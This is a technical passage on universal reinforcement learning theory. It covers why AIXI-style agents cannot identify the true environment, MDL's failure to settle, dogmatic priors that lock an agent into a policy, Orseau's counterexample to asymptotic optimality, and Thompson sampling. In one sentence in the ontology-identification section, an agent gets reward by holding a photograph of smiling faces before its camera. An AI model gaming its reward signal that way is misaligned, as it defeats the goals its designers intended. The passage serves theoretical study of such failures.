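Identification succeeds in some classes. If every candidate is a different fixed sequence, each wrong one eventually makes a mistake and can be ruled out. Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, give the example of a machine that prints the binary digits of π. The fraction 47627751/15160384 has the same first few dozen bits, but the two expansions eventually differ. There is no general limit on how long this takes. The sequences "ones for ever" and "n ones, then zeros for ever" agree for the first n steps, and n can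 be any number.

For random sources, according to Hutter, the law of large numbers serves the same purpose when the percepts are independent and identically distributed. The reasoning extends to stationary ergodic sources, whose statistics stay constant over time and can be estimated from a single long run, but to essentially nothing more general. Many real processes are not stationary and ergodic. Hutter's examples include volcanic eruptions and wars that irreversibly change the climate or the economy, and a driver's single second of inattention.

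In such worlds, early events can decide whether two candidates are distinguishable at all. Suppose P and ν make the same predictions after a first symbol of 1, but generate coin tosses with different biases after a first symbol of 0. The evidence then eliminates ν if the first symbol is 0, but never does if it is 1. Hutter points out that we therefore cannot sort the candidates in advance into groups of indistinguishable ones and ask the agent to identify only the right group, because the correct grouping depends on what happens.

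### Programs that no data can separate

The simplest obstacle to identifying the true program is that many programs compute the same function. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, show that the universal prior adds up the weights of machines that define the same distribution. If three machines with codes of 20, 23 and 25 bits all define the distribution μ, their shares of μ's weight stay at 86%, 11% and 3% whatever the data. Treating equivalent programs as one hypothesis would remove the problem, but no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function.

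Programs can also produce the same distribution through quite different mechanisms. One program might simulate an urn that starts with one black and one white ball. At each step it draws a ball at random and returns it together with another ball of the same colour. A second program picks a bias, the probability of black, uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and then tosses a coin with that bias at every step. The first program keeps a collection of balls that grows with each draw, while the second keeps a single fixed number. Yet both give every sequence of colours the same probability, so no sequence is evidence for one over the other. For example, the probability of two blacks in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 for the urn, and for the coin it is the average of the squared bias, which is also 1/3.

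Finally, two candidates may have different distributions but differ only about events that can no longer occur, as P and the fair coin do after the first 0. Bienvenu and colleagues describe a general way to construct such rivals. Given any machine M, let M′ first toss a coin and, depending on the result, either print zeros for ever or imitate M. Once M has printed a 1, the history is half as probable under M′ as under M, and this ratio never changes. With equal priors, the posterior probability of M is then 2/3 and that of M′ is 1/3. Replacing the zeros with any other behaviour that the history has already ruled out produces another rival that further data cannot eliminate. For an agent that acts, the events that no longer occur include the results of actions it has stopped taking, which the next section discusses.

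In AIXI's class, full identification is impossible for every μ. Wood and colleagues note that a universal mixture is itself a semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, so ξ is one of its own candidates. Its posterior weight is

w(ξ | e) = w(ξ) · ξ(e)/ξ(e) = w(ξ),

which is its prior weight, on every history and at every step. The true environment can therefore never hold more than 1 − w(ξ), even though the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones.

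### Choosing a single program

A practical learner may want to work with one model instead of a mixture. The minimum description length principle, or MDL, selects the candidate Q that minimizes

K(Q) − log₂ Q(e),

the number of bits needed to describe Q plus the number needed to encode the data with the help of Q. If K(Q) is log₂(1/w(Q)), this is the candidate with the highest posterior weight. In the example with a first symbol of 0, MDL selects the fair coin and keeps it for ever, although P is true.

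This kind of mistake does not harm MDL's predictions in the long run. Hutter proves that for any countable class containing μ, the predictions of the selected model merge with those of μ, just as the mixture's do. However, MDL's predictions converge more slowly. In a deterministic class, MDL tries the candidates in order of complexity and discards them one at a time, so if the true one is number 1,000, it can make 999 errors. The mixture makes at most log₂(1/w(μ)) errors, which is about 20 if candidate i has weight proportional to 1/i². Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, find the same exponential gap in the error bounds for random sources and show that it is unavoidable even for classes that contain only coins of fixed bias.

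MDL may also never settle on a model. In *Indefinitely Oscillating Martingales*, Leike and Hutter (2014) start from any source P that never stops being random and construct a Q of equal complexity for which the ratio Q(e)/P(e) keeps crossing 1. Because the complexities are equal, MDL selects Q when the ratio is above 1 and P when it is below, so it keeps switching between them.

The construction is easiest to follow as a betting strategy, with the ratio as the gambler's wealth.

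1. The gambler holds 1 − f, where f is a small number, and bets until the wealth reaches 1 + f or is gone. In a fair game, the chance of success is (1 − f)/(1 + f), which is at least 1 − 2f.
2. From 1 + f, the gambler bets until the wealth falls to 1 − f. If the stakes are large enough, this happens with probability 1.
3. The gambler repeats both steps with a smaller f each time. If all the values of f add up to at most δ/2, the chance of ever going broke is at most δ.

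With δ = 0.1, MDL therefore switches between P and Q forever with a probability of at least 90%. On these sequences the ratio tends to 1, so in a mixture with equal priors the Bayesian weights of both models converge to 1/2. Since both models make nearly the same predictions by then, the switching hardly affects accuracy, but Leike and Hutter warn that repeatedly replacing the model can take a lot of computation. Poland and Hutter, in *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, distinguish at least three ways of turning the selected models into predictions, one of which converges only if the selected model stabilizes.

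Large swings in a Bayesian's beliefs are rare. Leike and Hutter show that the belief in any hypothesis changes direction with swings of at least α no more than 1/α times on average, so no more than five times for swings of 0.2 or more. This average is taken over the agent's own mixture ξ. Because ξ dominates the true environment μ, an event's probability under μ is at most its probability under ξ divided by the prior weight w(μ). This bound is loose when w(μ) is tiny, so an agent that gave the truth so little weight may change its mind more often than it expected to.

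An algorithm may be unable to identify the true distribution even when the data determine it. A sequence of tosses determines a coin's bias, but Bienvenu and colleagues prove that if the bias can be any computable number, no algorithm can read the tosses and eventually settle on a correct program for it. The frequency of heads gives better and better approximations, but not a program for the exact value. Vitányi and Chater (2017), in *Identification of Probabilities*, show that the task becomes possible if an algorithm can list the candidate programs and all of them are certain to work, as with the rational biases. When the data are dependent, their method finds only some distribution for which the sequence is typical, so it could reasonably identify the coin that starts out as P as a fair one.

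### When it matters which program is true

Whether failing to identify the true program is a defect depends on the agent's goals. Hutter observes that people mostly use models to predict, and that predictions are useful because decisions depend on them. By that standard, it doesn't matter which of two models an agent uses if both make the same predictions. This holds for AIXI because its rewards are part of its percepts, so the value of a policy in a candidate environment depends only on the probabilities of those percepts. If two programs assign the same probabilities to all percepts for every sequence of actions, every policy has the same value under both, and the agent loses nothing by being unsure which one is true.

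The situation is different if the agent's goals concern what is in the world. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, argues that most goals are of this kind. If an agent gets reward when its camera shows smiling faces, it can get that reward by holding a photograph in front of the camera. Soares considers an agent whose goal is to make diamond, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. Its hypotheses are Turing machines, so to score a plan it would have to identify what represents those atoms in a machine that may describe physics in unfamiliar terms. Soares calls this the ontology identification problem and leaves it open.

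Non-identifiability makes that problem worse. Suppose a 20-bit program simulates a vault full of diamond, and a 17-bit program simulates only the picture of the vault that reaches the camera. If the two programs always produce the same percepts, the second has eight times the weight of the first, and no amount of evidence changes that ratio. The agent's estimate of how much diamond exists is a ninth of the amount in the first program's vault. On a universal machine where the first program is three bits shorter than the second, the estimate would be eight ninths of that amount. The choice of machine hardly matters for long-run prediction, but it would determine what the agent believes about the quantity it cares about.

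One possible objection is that good models of the same world tend to share concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, cite evidence for this: children learn words from a few examples, and different neural networks develop similar internal representations. They ask when such agreement is guaranteed. In their setup, two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, the hidden variable accounts for the whole connection between the observations, so X₁ and X₂ are independent given its value. Alice wants to be sure her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable he uses.

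Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure her variable is a function of Bob's exactly when hers can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. The condition is sufficient because any variable that accounts for the connection between X₁ and X₂, as Bob's does, must determine anything that can be computed from either one alone. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, or X₂, and Alice's variable would then have to be a function of each. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which can be measured in any large region of the gas. The result also holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

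In the urn and coin example, let X₁ be the odd-numbered draws and X₂ the even-numbered ones. Either set determines the long-run share of black, and given that share the two sets are independent. The share therefore has a counterpart in both programs, as the coin's bias in one and the urn's limiting composition in the other, but the balls have no counterpart in the coin program. Similarly, the theorem could help an agent locate diamond that leaves traces in many separate observations, but it does not help with the vault, where the percepts are the same whether or not the diamond is there.

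## What the agent never learns about actions it does not take

Unlike a predictor, which sees the same percepts whatever it believes, an agent chooses actions that determine which of its predictions it can check. Two candidate programs can therefore make the same predictions about what follows the agent's usual actions but completely different predictions about what would follow other actions. Solomonoff's convergence theorem still holds for the agent, but it covers only the percepts that follow the actions the agent actually takes.

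### The value of the agent's own policy

Suppose μ has positive prior weight and some policy π acts in μ. It can be any policy, good or bad. Then, with probability 1,

V(π, ξ | h) − V(π, μ | h) tends to 0 as the history h grows.

On-policy value convergence means that the reward the agent expects from its own policy approaches the reward the policy actually brings on average. Leike derives this in three steps from the results on merging.

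1. A fixed policy π turns each environment into an ordinary probability distribution over histories. The factor π(a‖e) is the same for μ and ξ, so dominance carries over.
2. By Blackwell and Dubins's theorem, the mixture's predictions under π merge strongly with the true ones. The largest difference in probability over all future events tends to 0.
3. The value of π is the expectation of the discounted return, which lies between 0 and 1. If two distributions differ by at most d on every event, their expectations of such a quantity also differ by at most d. The two values therefore converge.

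Strong merging is needed here only because the return may depend on the distant future. If the effective horizon is bounded, weak merging is enough, and almost weak merging still makes the average error over time tend to 0. Leike uses the result for almost weak merging to show that an agent with the speed prior learns the value of its own policy, on average over time, in every environment whose probabilities an algorithm can estimate in polynomial time. The theorem also holds for an agent that plans with the single model MDL selects.

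The three steps require π itself to generate the history. The mixture's estimate of what another policy σ would earn from now on depends on its probabilities for percepts after actions that π avoids, which the three steps do not constrain. The agent therefore learns the value of its own actions but not, in Leike's words, the value of "counterfactual actions that it does not take".

A Bayes-optimal agent such as AIXI can keep underrating an untried action because it has no reason to try it. If it overrates the action, it will try it and discover the error. The agent's policy has the highest value in the mixture, so it never rates an alternative above its own policy. Since its estimate for that policy becomes accurate, in the long run it rates no alternative above what its own policy truly earns. If an alternative would truly earn more, the agent must therefore be underestimating it.

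### Why the agent in the example never takes R

In the three-environment example, a long history of L all but eliminates ν₃, so the weights of ν₁ and ν₂ tend to 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Taking R from now on has a value of 1 in ν₁ and 0 in ν₂, so in the mixture it is worth

0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0 = 0.375,

and L for ever is worth 0.6. The Bayes-optimal agent takes L. Since the true environment is ν₁, it earns 0.6 per step for ever where 1 was available. On-policy value convergence holds perfectly well throughout: the agent expects 0.6 from its policy and gets 0.6.

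The table gives the agent's estimates after several records, to show whether an unusual run of luck with L would eventually lead it to try R.

| Record so far, all with L | Weight of ν₃ | Value of R | Value of L for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.560 |
| 10 wins in a row | 0.004 | 0.373 | 0.599 |
| 60 wins and 40 losses | 0.000 | 0.375 | 0.600 |
| 10 losses in a row | 0.935 | 0.024 | 0.413 |

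Losses make L look worse, but they make R look much worse, because they are evidence for ν₃, where the first R is also ruinous. No record can make R look better than L. Taking L for ever is worth at least 0.4 in each of the three candidates, and therefore in any mixture of them. The value of R equals the posterior weight of ν₁, which cannot exceed 3/8 = 0.375 while ν₁ and ν₂ stay in the ratio 3 to 5. Planning to take R later doesn't help, because the same comparison applies then. The argument doesn't depend on the discount factor, so a more patient agent behaves in the same way.

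If the prior weights of ν₁ and ν₂ are swapped, so that ν₁ has 0.5 and ν₂ has 0.3, a history of L pushes the weight of ν₁ towards 0.625. That is more than 0.6, so once the evidence against ν₃ is strong enough, the agent takes R and earns 1 for ever (in ν₂ it would earn 0 for ever). Up to that point, the two agents make identical predictions about L. They differ only in the ratio of these two prior weights, which taking L cannot change, and this ratio determines whether they earn 0.6 or 1.

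### Classes in which a Bayesian agent learns to act well

This cannot happen in some classes of environments. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* calls a policy self-optimizing if its average reward approaches the best achievable average in every environment of the class. The main theorem is that if a self-optimizing policy exists for a class, the Bayes-optimal policy is also self-optimizing.

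The proof resembles the argument from dominance. Let the loss of a policy in ν be the optimal value in ν minus the value of that policy. Losses are never negative. If σ is any other policy, then

w(μ) · (Bayes loss in μ) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (Bayes loss in ν) ≤ Σ w(ν) · (loss of σ in ν).

The first inequality drops every term except the one for μ. The second holds because the Bayes-optimal policy has the highest average value, and therefore the lowest average loss. If σ loses at most 0.001 per step in every candidate and μ has weight 0.01, the Bayes-optimal policy loses at most 0.1 per step in μ. This bound shrinks to 0 as the losses of σ do.

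Hutter applies the theorem to ergodic Markov decision processes. In a Markov decision process, the next percept depends only on the latest percept, called the state, and the latest action. The process is ergodic if some policy visits every state infinitely often. Every state can then be reached from every other, so the agent can try any action and still return to the state it was in. A simple self-optimizing policy for a lifetime of m steps acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities and then follows the best policy for those estimates. With m = 1,000,000, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1% of the lifetime. The error of the estimates is then about 1/√10,000, also 1%, apart from constants that depend on the process. Since this policy is self-optimizing, the Bayes-optimal policy is too, for any positive prior weights.

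With discounting, the effective horizon must grow without limit, as it does when the weight of step t is proportional to 1/t². Exploration then takes up a vanishing share of that horizon. A constant discount factor does not meet this condition.

Leike reports that the discounted version of the theorem has caused great confusion. It does not guarantee that the Bayes-optimal agent converges to the optimal value whenever some other policy does so in every environment. In the three-environment example, the policy "R at every step" earns the maximum in ν₁. It earns 0 in ν₂ and ν₃, but nothing better is available there after the first R, so from then on its value is optimal in all three environments. The theorem, however, requires the comparison policies to do well in every candidate environment on the same history, the one that actually occurs. After a history of L, no policy does well in both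 ν₁ and ν₂, because ν₁ requires R and ν₂ rules it out. As Leike reads the theorem, a Bayesian agent learns enough to act optimally if a policy that explores enough has generated its history, but the theorem does not imply that the agent's own policy explores enough.

### Orseau's counterexample

AIXI's class contains many environments that are not ergodic, so Hutter's theorem does not apply to it. This left open whether AIXI would still learn to act well eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two precise versions of this goal. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h) tends to 0 in every environment μ of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of the gap over all steps so far tends to 0, which allows bad decisions to continue forever if the fraction of steps they take up tends to 0. Hutter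 had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal for all computable stochastic environments, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it is not.

The version of the proof in Leike's thesis starts from a deterministic environment μ with two actions, which we can call "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of 1/2. Exploring starts a stretch of zero rewards, after which the agent can choose again. If the agent explores at step t, this stretch lasts long enough to cover all but 1/t of its remaining discount weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, exploring at step 1,000 leads to 66 steps of zero reward.

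1. Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent explores infinitely often in μ. Whenever it does so at step t, the true value of its policy is at most 1/t.
2. By on-policy value convergence, the agent's own estimate of that value must also tend to 0 at these steps.
3. But the estimate cannot tend to 0. Every percept agrees with μ, so the weight of μ never falls below w(μ). Staying is worth 1/2 in μ, so the agent's best plan is always worth at least w(μ)/2 in the mixture.
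4. The agent therefore explores only finitely often, and after some step t₀ it stays for ever.

Now let ν be an environment that behaves like μ up to step t₀ and afterwards gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent explores. A program for ν needs only the program for μ, the number t₀ and the new rule, so ν is in the class. The agent receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never explores again. It receives a reward of 1/2 at every step instead of 1, so the average gap tends to 1/2.

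Orseau calls this the good enough effect. The agent eventually settles for its current strategy because it expects no net gain in reward from exploring further. Lattimore and Hutter find the result somewhat surprising, since researchers normally assume that Bayesian agents balance exploring and collecting reward in a principled way. Unlike the three-environment example, the proof needs no irreversible action. The agent in ν could explore at any time, and the information that would correct its policy is one step away.

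*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes an agent whose prior gives weight 1/2 to an environment ν∞ and weight 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each of the environments ν₀, ν₁, ν₂ and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life. But if it explores at step 100 and gets a reward of 0, it never explores again. If that reward rules out ν₀ to ν₁₀₀, the remaining numbered environments have a total prior weight of 1/204 and a total posterior weight of 1/103. The chance of being in one of them is then less than 1%, which does not justify giving up a reliable reward.

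### Priors that enforce an arbitrary policy

Orseau's agent stops exploring for a reason that depends on its experience, but Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a universal prior can prevent exploration from the first step. For any computable policy π, they construct a dogmatic prior that makes AIXI follow π as long as it expects π to yield more than a small amount ε of future reward.

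Leike's thesis pairs each environment ν with a twin that behaves exactly like ν while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever after the first action that π would not take. Since π is computable, the twin of any environment in AIXI's class is also in the class. The new prior keeps a fraction ε of each ν's old weight on ν and moves the remaining 1 − ε to its twin. Every environment still has positive weight, so this is a valid universal prior, and all the convergence theorems apply to it.

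While the agent follows π, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to every percept, so the evidence never changes the shares ε and 1 − ε. The agent then compares two values:

- Following π is worth V(π, ξ | h), the same as under the old prior, because the twins make no difference on this path.
- Any other action is worth at most ε × 1 + (1 − ε) × 0 = ε.

With ε = 0.01, the agent abandons π only if it expects π to earn less than 0.01. Suppose the task is to predict bits for a reward of 1 per correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. AIXI with this prior still follows π, even though π earns 1/3 on average, less than the 1/2 expected from random guessing. Leike and Hutter point out that a dogmatic prior can likewise keep the agent playing a mediocre slot machine forever, or repeating any loop that gives some reward.

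The three-environment example contains such a pair. ν₂ is the twin of ν₁ for the policy "always L". The two are identical while the agent takes L, but ν₂ gives a reward of 0 forever after the first R. The share left to ν₁ is 3/8, so this is a dogmatic prior with ε = 0.375, and L gives a reward of 0.6.

Twins cannot lock the agent into a policy in the ergodic class, because an environment that gives zero reward forever after one wrong action is not ergodic. This is why Leike and Hutter name ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing effective horizon as a notable exception to their results. They expect AIXI's problem to affect other mixtures over environments that respond to the agent's actions, if the prior weights can be arbitrary.

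### Why prediction tolerates a bad machine and action does not

If a predictor of deterministic sequences uses a different universal machine, it makes at most about one more error for each bit the change adds to the length of the programs. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

On the machine that produces the dogmatic prior, ordinary programs need only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits at most, which is 7 bits for ε = 0.01 and 10 bits for ε = 0.001. Changing to this machine can cause a predictor to make up to ten more errors, but it can lock an agent into one policy for the rest of its life.

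When a predictor's false belief affects its predictions, the resulting errors lower the weight of the candidate programs responsible, so a prior advantage of ten bits soon disappears. An agent can't check its predictions about an action it avoids, so a false belief about that action never produces an error. The belief still affects the agent's behaviour, and the programs that imply it keep their advantage permanently.

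Leike and Hutter's indifference prior goes wrong in a different way. It applies to an agent that cares only about the first m steps. When there are two possible actions, the prior uses a new machine whose programs begin with m extra bits, one for each step. If a step's bit is 0, the machine passes the agent's action to the original program. If it is 1, the machine passes the opposite action. All 2^m patterns of bits have the same weight.

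For m = 1, each old program now has two versions of equal length, one that receives the agent's real action and one that receives the other action. Whether the agent takes L or R, half of the program's weight responds to L and half to R, so the total is the same. The argument extends to all m steps, so the mixture's probabilities for the percepts do not depend on the actions. Every policy therefore has the same value and is Bayes-optimal, and what the agent does depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

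This prior is easier to dismiss than the dogmatic one. It needs m extra bits for a lifetime of m steps, and it stops working if the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same. Leike and Hutter note that prediction has a similar weakness, because the error theorem does not guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m steps on a machine whose shortest program is longer than m bits. The dogmatic prior needs only a few bits and has no counterpart in prediction.

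### Standards that every policy can meet

AIXI has some optimality properties that hold for any class of environments, but the bad priors show how weak they are. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment of the class and better in at least one. Hutter proved that every Bayes-optimal policy has this property, since a policy that dominated it would have a higher average value.

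In a small class of environments, Pareto optimality can exclude some policies. In the three-environment example, "R once, then L for ever" is not Pareto optimal, because "R for ever" gets more reward in ν₁ and the same in ν₂ and ν₃. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy σ gets more reward than a policy π in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both can produce. The class also contains an environment that reproduces the percepts of that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the next action is the one π takes, and 0 for ever otherwise. π gets more reward than σ there, so σ does not dominate π. This environment is computable even if π is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Since the argument works for any pair of policies, Pareto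 optimality does not distinguish AIXI from an agent that repeats one action for ever.

The other property is AIXI's optimality on average under its own prior. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a policy's prior-weighted average value in 2007 as a measure of intelligence, so AIXI gets the top score if the measure and the agent use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show what happens when they do not:

- With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI scores arbitrarily close to the lowest score that any policy can get on the original measure.
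- For any AIXI with the original prior, there is a measure on which it scores almost 0 and other policies score almost 1. That measure puts nearly all its weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action brings 0 for ever and any other first action brings 1 for ever.
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, there is a measure on which it scores almost as high as any policy can.

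Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, because its claim to be optimal depends on the choice of machine.

### Exploration that pays, and the search for a natural machine

One could object that these results make AIXI sound more passive than it is. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI implicitly solves the trade-off between exploring and collecting reward, because its plans already count the benefit of what it expects to learn. Unlike an agent with a novelty bonus, it explores only where it expects the information to be useful. Leike agrees that the Bayes-optimal policy does more than exploit what it knows.

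A small change to the example supports this. Let R in ν₂ still pay 0, but let the agent go back to L afterwards. Once the agent has all but eliminated ν₃, it can try R once and act on the result. With probability 0.375 it earns 1 for ever, and otherwise it loses one step and then earns 0.6 for ever. This plan is worth

0.375 + 0.625 × γ × 0.6 = 0.375 × (1 + γ),

which exceeds 0.6 whenever γ is above 0.6. With γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.71. The agent tries R, although its posterior weights are exactly the same as before and R still looks more likely to fail than to succeed.

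The reply shows that AIXI explores, but not that it explores enough. AIXI stops exploring when it expects little benefit from it, which can result from either certainty or pessimism. Genewein and colleagues describe the favourable case, in which AIXI naturally stops once it is sufficiently certain about its environment. In the original example, the agent never tries R even though it is far from certain what R does, giving ν₁ a probability of 0.375 and ν₂ 0.625.

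If the three candidates have weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, avoiding R is the right decision, because always taking L has an expected value of 0.56 at the start and R has 0.3. Avoiding R is a fault only if the prior might be badly wrong, and for an agent that starts with only a universal machine, little seems to justify one set of weights over another.

A second reply is therefore to look for a better machine. The machines behind the dogmatic and indifference priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say we should regard them as unnatural, but it is difficult to define "natural" in a way that excludes them. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to give each universal machine a weight based on how easily other machines simulate it. In effect, a random walk moves between machines and is more likely to move to those with short interpreters. The natural machines would be the ones where it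 spends most of its time. Müller found that the walk has no stationary distribution, so it does not define a long-run share of time for each machine.

Another proposal is to pick a reference machine and accept only machines that have short interpreters in both directions. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine. Their figures also suggest that the rule would exclude the indifference prior for a long lifetime, which needs an interpreter of m bits, but would be much less effective against a dogmatic prior for a simple policy. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes about 10 extra bits for ε = 0.001. In the other direction, the interpreter mainly has to describe the reference machine, ε and the policy π, and a policy such as "always L" has a very short description.

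Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest that training an approximate universal predictor on as much data from interesting sources as possible may remedy this. Such training would help if the data include what happens after actions the agent would avoid. In the three-environment example, one record of R in the agent's environment would settle whether ν₁ or ν₂ is true, but a million more records of L would leave the ratio at 3 to 5.

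Orseau's result would hold even with a perfectly natural machine. *AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a software demonstration of universal agents, states the theorem for every Bayes-optimal policy over any class that contains all computable environments. The proof uses only the fact that μ has positive weight, so a better prior can delay the last exploratory action but cannot keep the agent exploring forever. An agent needs a different action rule to converge to optimal behaviour throughout this class. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) lists several candidates, including agents that seek information, explore in bursts, or sample an environment from the posterior and act as if it were true.

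## Exploration methods that recover the missing knowledge

Researchers have proposed several agents that, unlike AIXI, keep testing actions while they are unsure what those actions do. Most use AIXI's mixture and Bayesian updating, and change only the rule that turns beliefs into actions. In the three-environment example, every reward-seeking agent described below eventually takes R. If ν₁ is the true environment, the agent's reward then rises from 0.6 per step to 1, or very nearly 1.

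### Three standards of asymptotic optimality

Let the gap at step t be V\*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h), where h is the history before that step. The strong and weak standards from the last section and a third standard differ in how this gap must shrink.

| Standard | Requirement in every environment μ of the class | Bad decisions that may continue for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | with probability 1, the gap tends to 0 | none above any fixed size |
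| Weak | with probability 1, the average gap over all steps so far tends to 0 | decisions of any size, on a vanishing fraction of steps |
| In mean | the expected gap at step t tends to 0 | decisions of any size, with a probability that tends to 0 |

Strong optimality implies both weak optimality and optimality in mean. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) point out in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that neither of these weaker standards implies the other. If the gap is always 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise, the policy is weakly optimal but not optimal in mean. A policy can also be optimal in mean but not weakly optimal. Let block k run from step 2^k to step 2^(k+1) − 1, and let the gap be 1 throughout the block with probability 1/k, independently of the other blocks, and 0 otherwise. The expected gap tends to 0. But the probabilities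 1/k add up to infinity, so with probability 1 the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks, and at the end of each of these blocks, it has been 1 for at least half of all steps so far.

All three standards compare the agent's value with the best value still available, so they don't count any value it has permanently lost while exploring. The next section discusses these losses.

### Why no deterministic policy is strongly optimal

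Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2011 that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal over all computable environments, whatever computable discount function the agent uses. Here is the proof for a discount factor of 0.9.

1. In environment μ, the action "up" pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. Three downs in a row use up 27% of the agent's remaining discount weight, so a policy that is about to play them has a value of at most 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.36.
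2. The value of a strongly optimal policy in μ tends to 0.5. It can therefore play three downs in a row only finitely often, and there is a step T after which it never does.
3. Let ν be the same as μ up to step T. After that, the third down in a row pays 1, and so does every later down.
4. The policy receives the same percepts in ν as in μ, so it never plays the three downs and earns at most 0.5. "Down for ever" is worth 0.9² = 0.81, so the gap stays at 0.31 or more.

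For other discount functions, the length of the run changes and the gap is at least 1/4. Orseau's argument against AIXI has a similar structure, but this argument applies to any rule that picks a definite action after each history, whether or not the rule is Bayesian.

The argument does not hold for every stochastic policy. Suppose the agent plays down with probability t^(−1/3) at step t, independently of its other choices, which is 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step 1,000,000. The chance that three downs in a row start at step t is about 1/t. These chances add up to infinity, so the agent plays such runs infinitely often and finds the reward in ν. Its value in μ still tends to 0.5, because at any late step it is unlikely to play down in the near future. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, say the key advantage of stochastic policies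 is that the probability of exploring can go to 0 while the agent still explores infinitely often.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal. For any such policy π, there is an environment that gives reward 0 for the action π would take and reward 1 for any other. This environment is computable because π is, and the gap between the optimal value and π's value is 1 at every step. Leike later constructed a weakly optimal agent that is limit computable: an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that eventually settles on the agent's action, but it gives no sign of when it has settled.

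The second limit concerns far-sighted agents. If step k has a discount weight of 1/(k(k + 1)), an agent at step t places half of its remaining weight on the next t steps. An environment can require t steps of lower-reward actions, starting at step t, before it gives its best reward. An agent that keeps trying these sequences loses value on a fixed fraction of its life, but if it stops trying them, it misses the reward. No deterministic policy, computable or not, is weakly optimal under this discounting. By contrast, Hutter's theorem for ergodic Markov decision processes needs a growing horizon.

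Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent for deterministic environments with a constant discount factor. It keeps a list of all candidate models and normally follows the best policy for the first one that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it starts a burst of random actions that lasts about log n steps. In its first million steps, it starts about 14 bursts, which take roughly 100 steps in total. If its current model would make it lose reward on a non-vanishing fraction of steps, infinitely many bursts begin at such steps. With two actions, a burst has about a one in a thousand chance (2⁻¹⁰) of matching the truly best policy for ten steps. This chance does not shrink over time, so with probability 1 some burst eventually reveals that the model is false.

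Random bursts are a crude way to explore because they don't depend on what the agent already knows. The methods below use the posterior to choose what to test.

### Thompson sampling

William Thompson proposed this method in 1933 for what are now called bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The version of Leike and colleagues takes as input a countable class of environments, a prior, and a sequence of tolerances εₜ that falls to 0. It then repeats three steps:

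1. Draw one environment ρ at random, with probabilities equal to the current posterior weights.
2. Follow the best policy for ρ for one effective horizon, calculated with tolerance εₜ.
3. Update the posterior on everything that happened, and draw again.

In the three-environment example, once the evidence has nearly ruled out ν₃, the agent draws ν₁, for which the best policy is R, with probability 0.375 and ν₂ with probability 0.625. The chance of ten draws without R is 0.625¹⁰, or 0.9%. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 1%, the agent follows each draw for 44 steps and spends an average of 73 more steps on L before it takes R. The first reward of 1 from R then rules out ν₂.

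AIXI has the same posterior weights but uses them to average over the candidates, and the average always favours L. Thompson sampling follows each candidate's optimal policy with probability equal to its weight, even when that weight is small, so no candidate can keep its weight forever without the agent testing that policy.

Leike and colleagues turn this idea into a proof that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean.

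1. In the long run, nearly all the posterior weight lies on finitely many candidates whose weights do not tend to 0. With probability 1, μ is one of them.
2. Predictions about the agent's own policy converge. With high probability, these candidates therefore nearly agree with μ about what will happen under that policy.
3. The agent's own policy includes a lottery over the candidates' best policies. If a candidate has weight 0.1, the agent follows its best policy for two consecutive periods with probability 0.01. A disagreement of 0.5 about the results of that best policy would then show up as a disagreement of at least 0.005 about the agent's own policy. Since disagreements of the second kind vanish, those of the first kind do too.
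4. Suppose the agent draws ρ. The best policy for μ is worth about as much in ρ as in μ. The best policy for ρ is worth at least that much in ρ, and about the same in μ. It is therefore nearly optimal in the true environment.

The proof works as long as the remaining candidates agree about the policies the agent might follow, even if the posterior does not identify μ.

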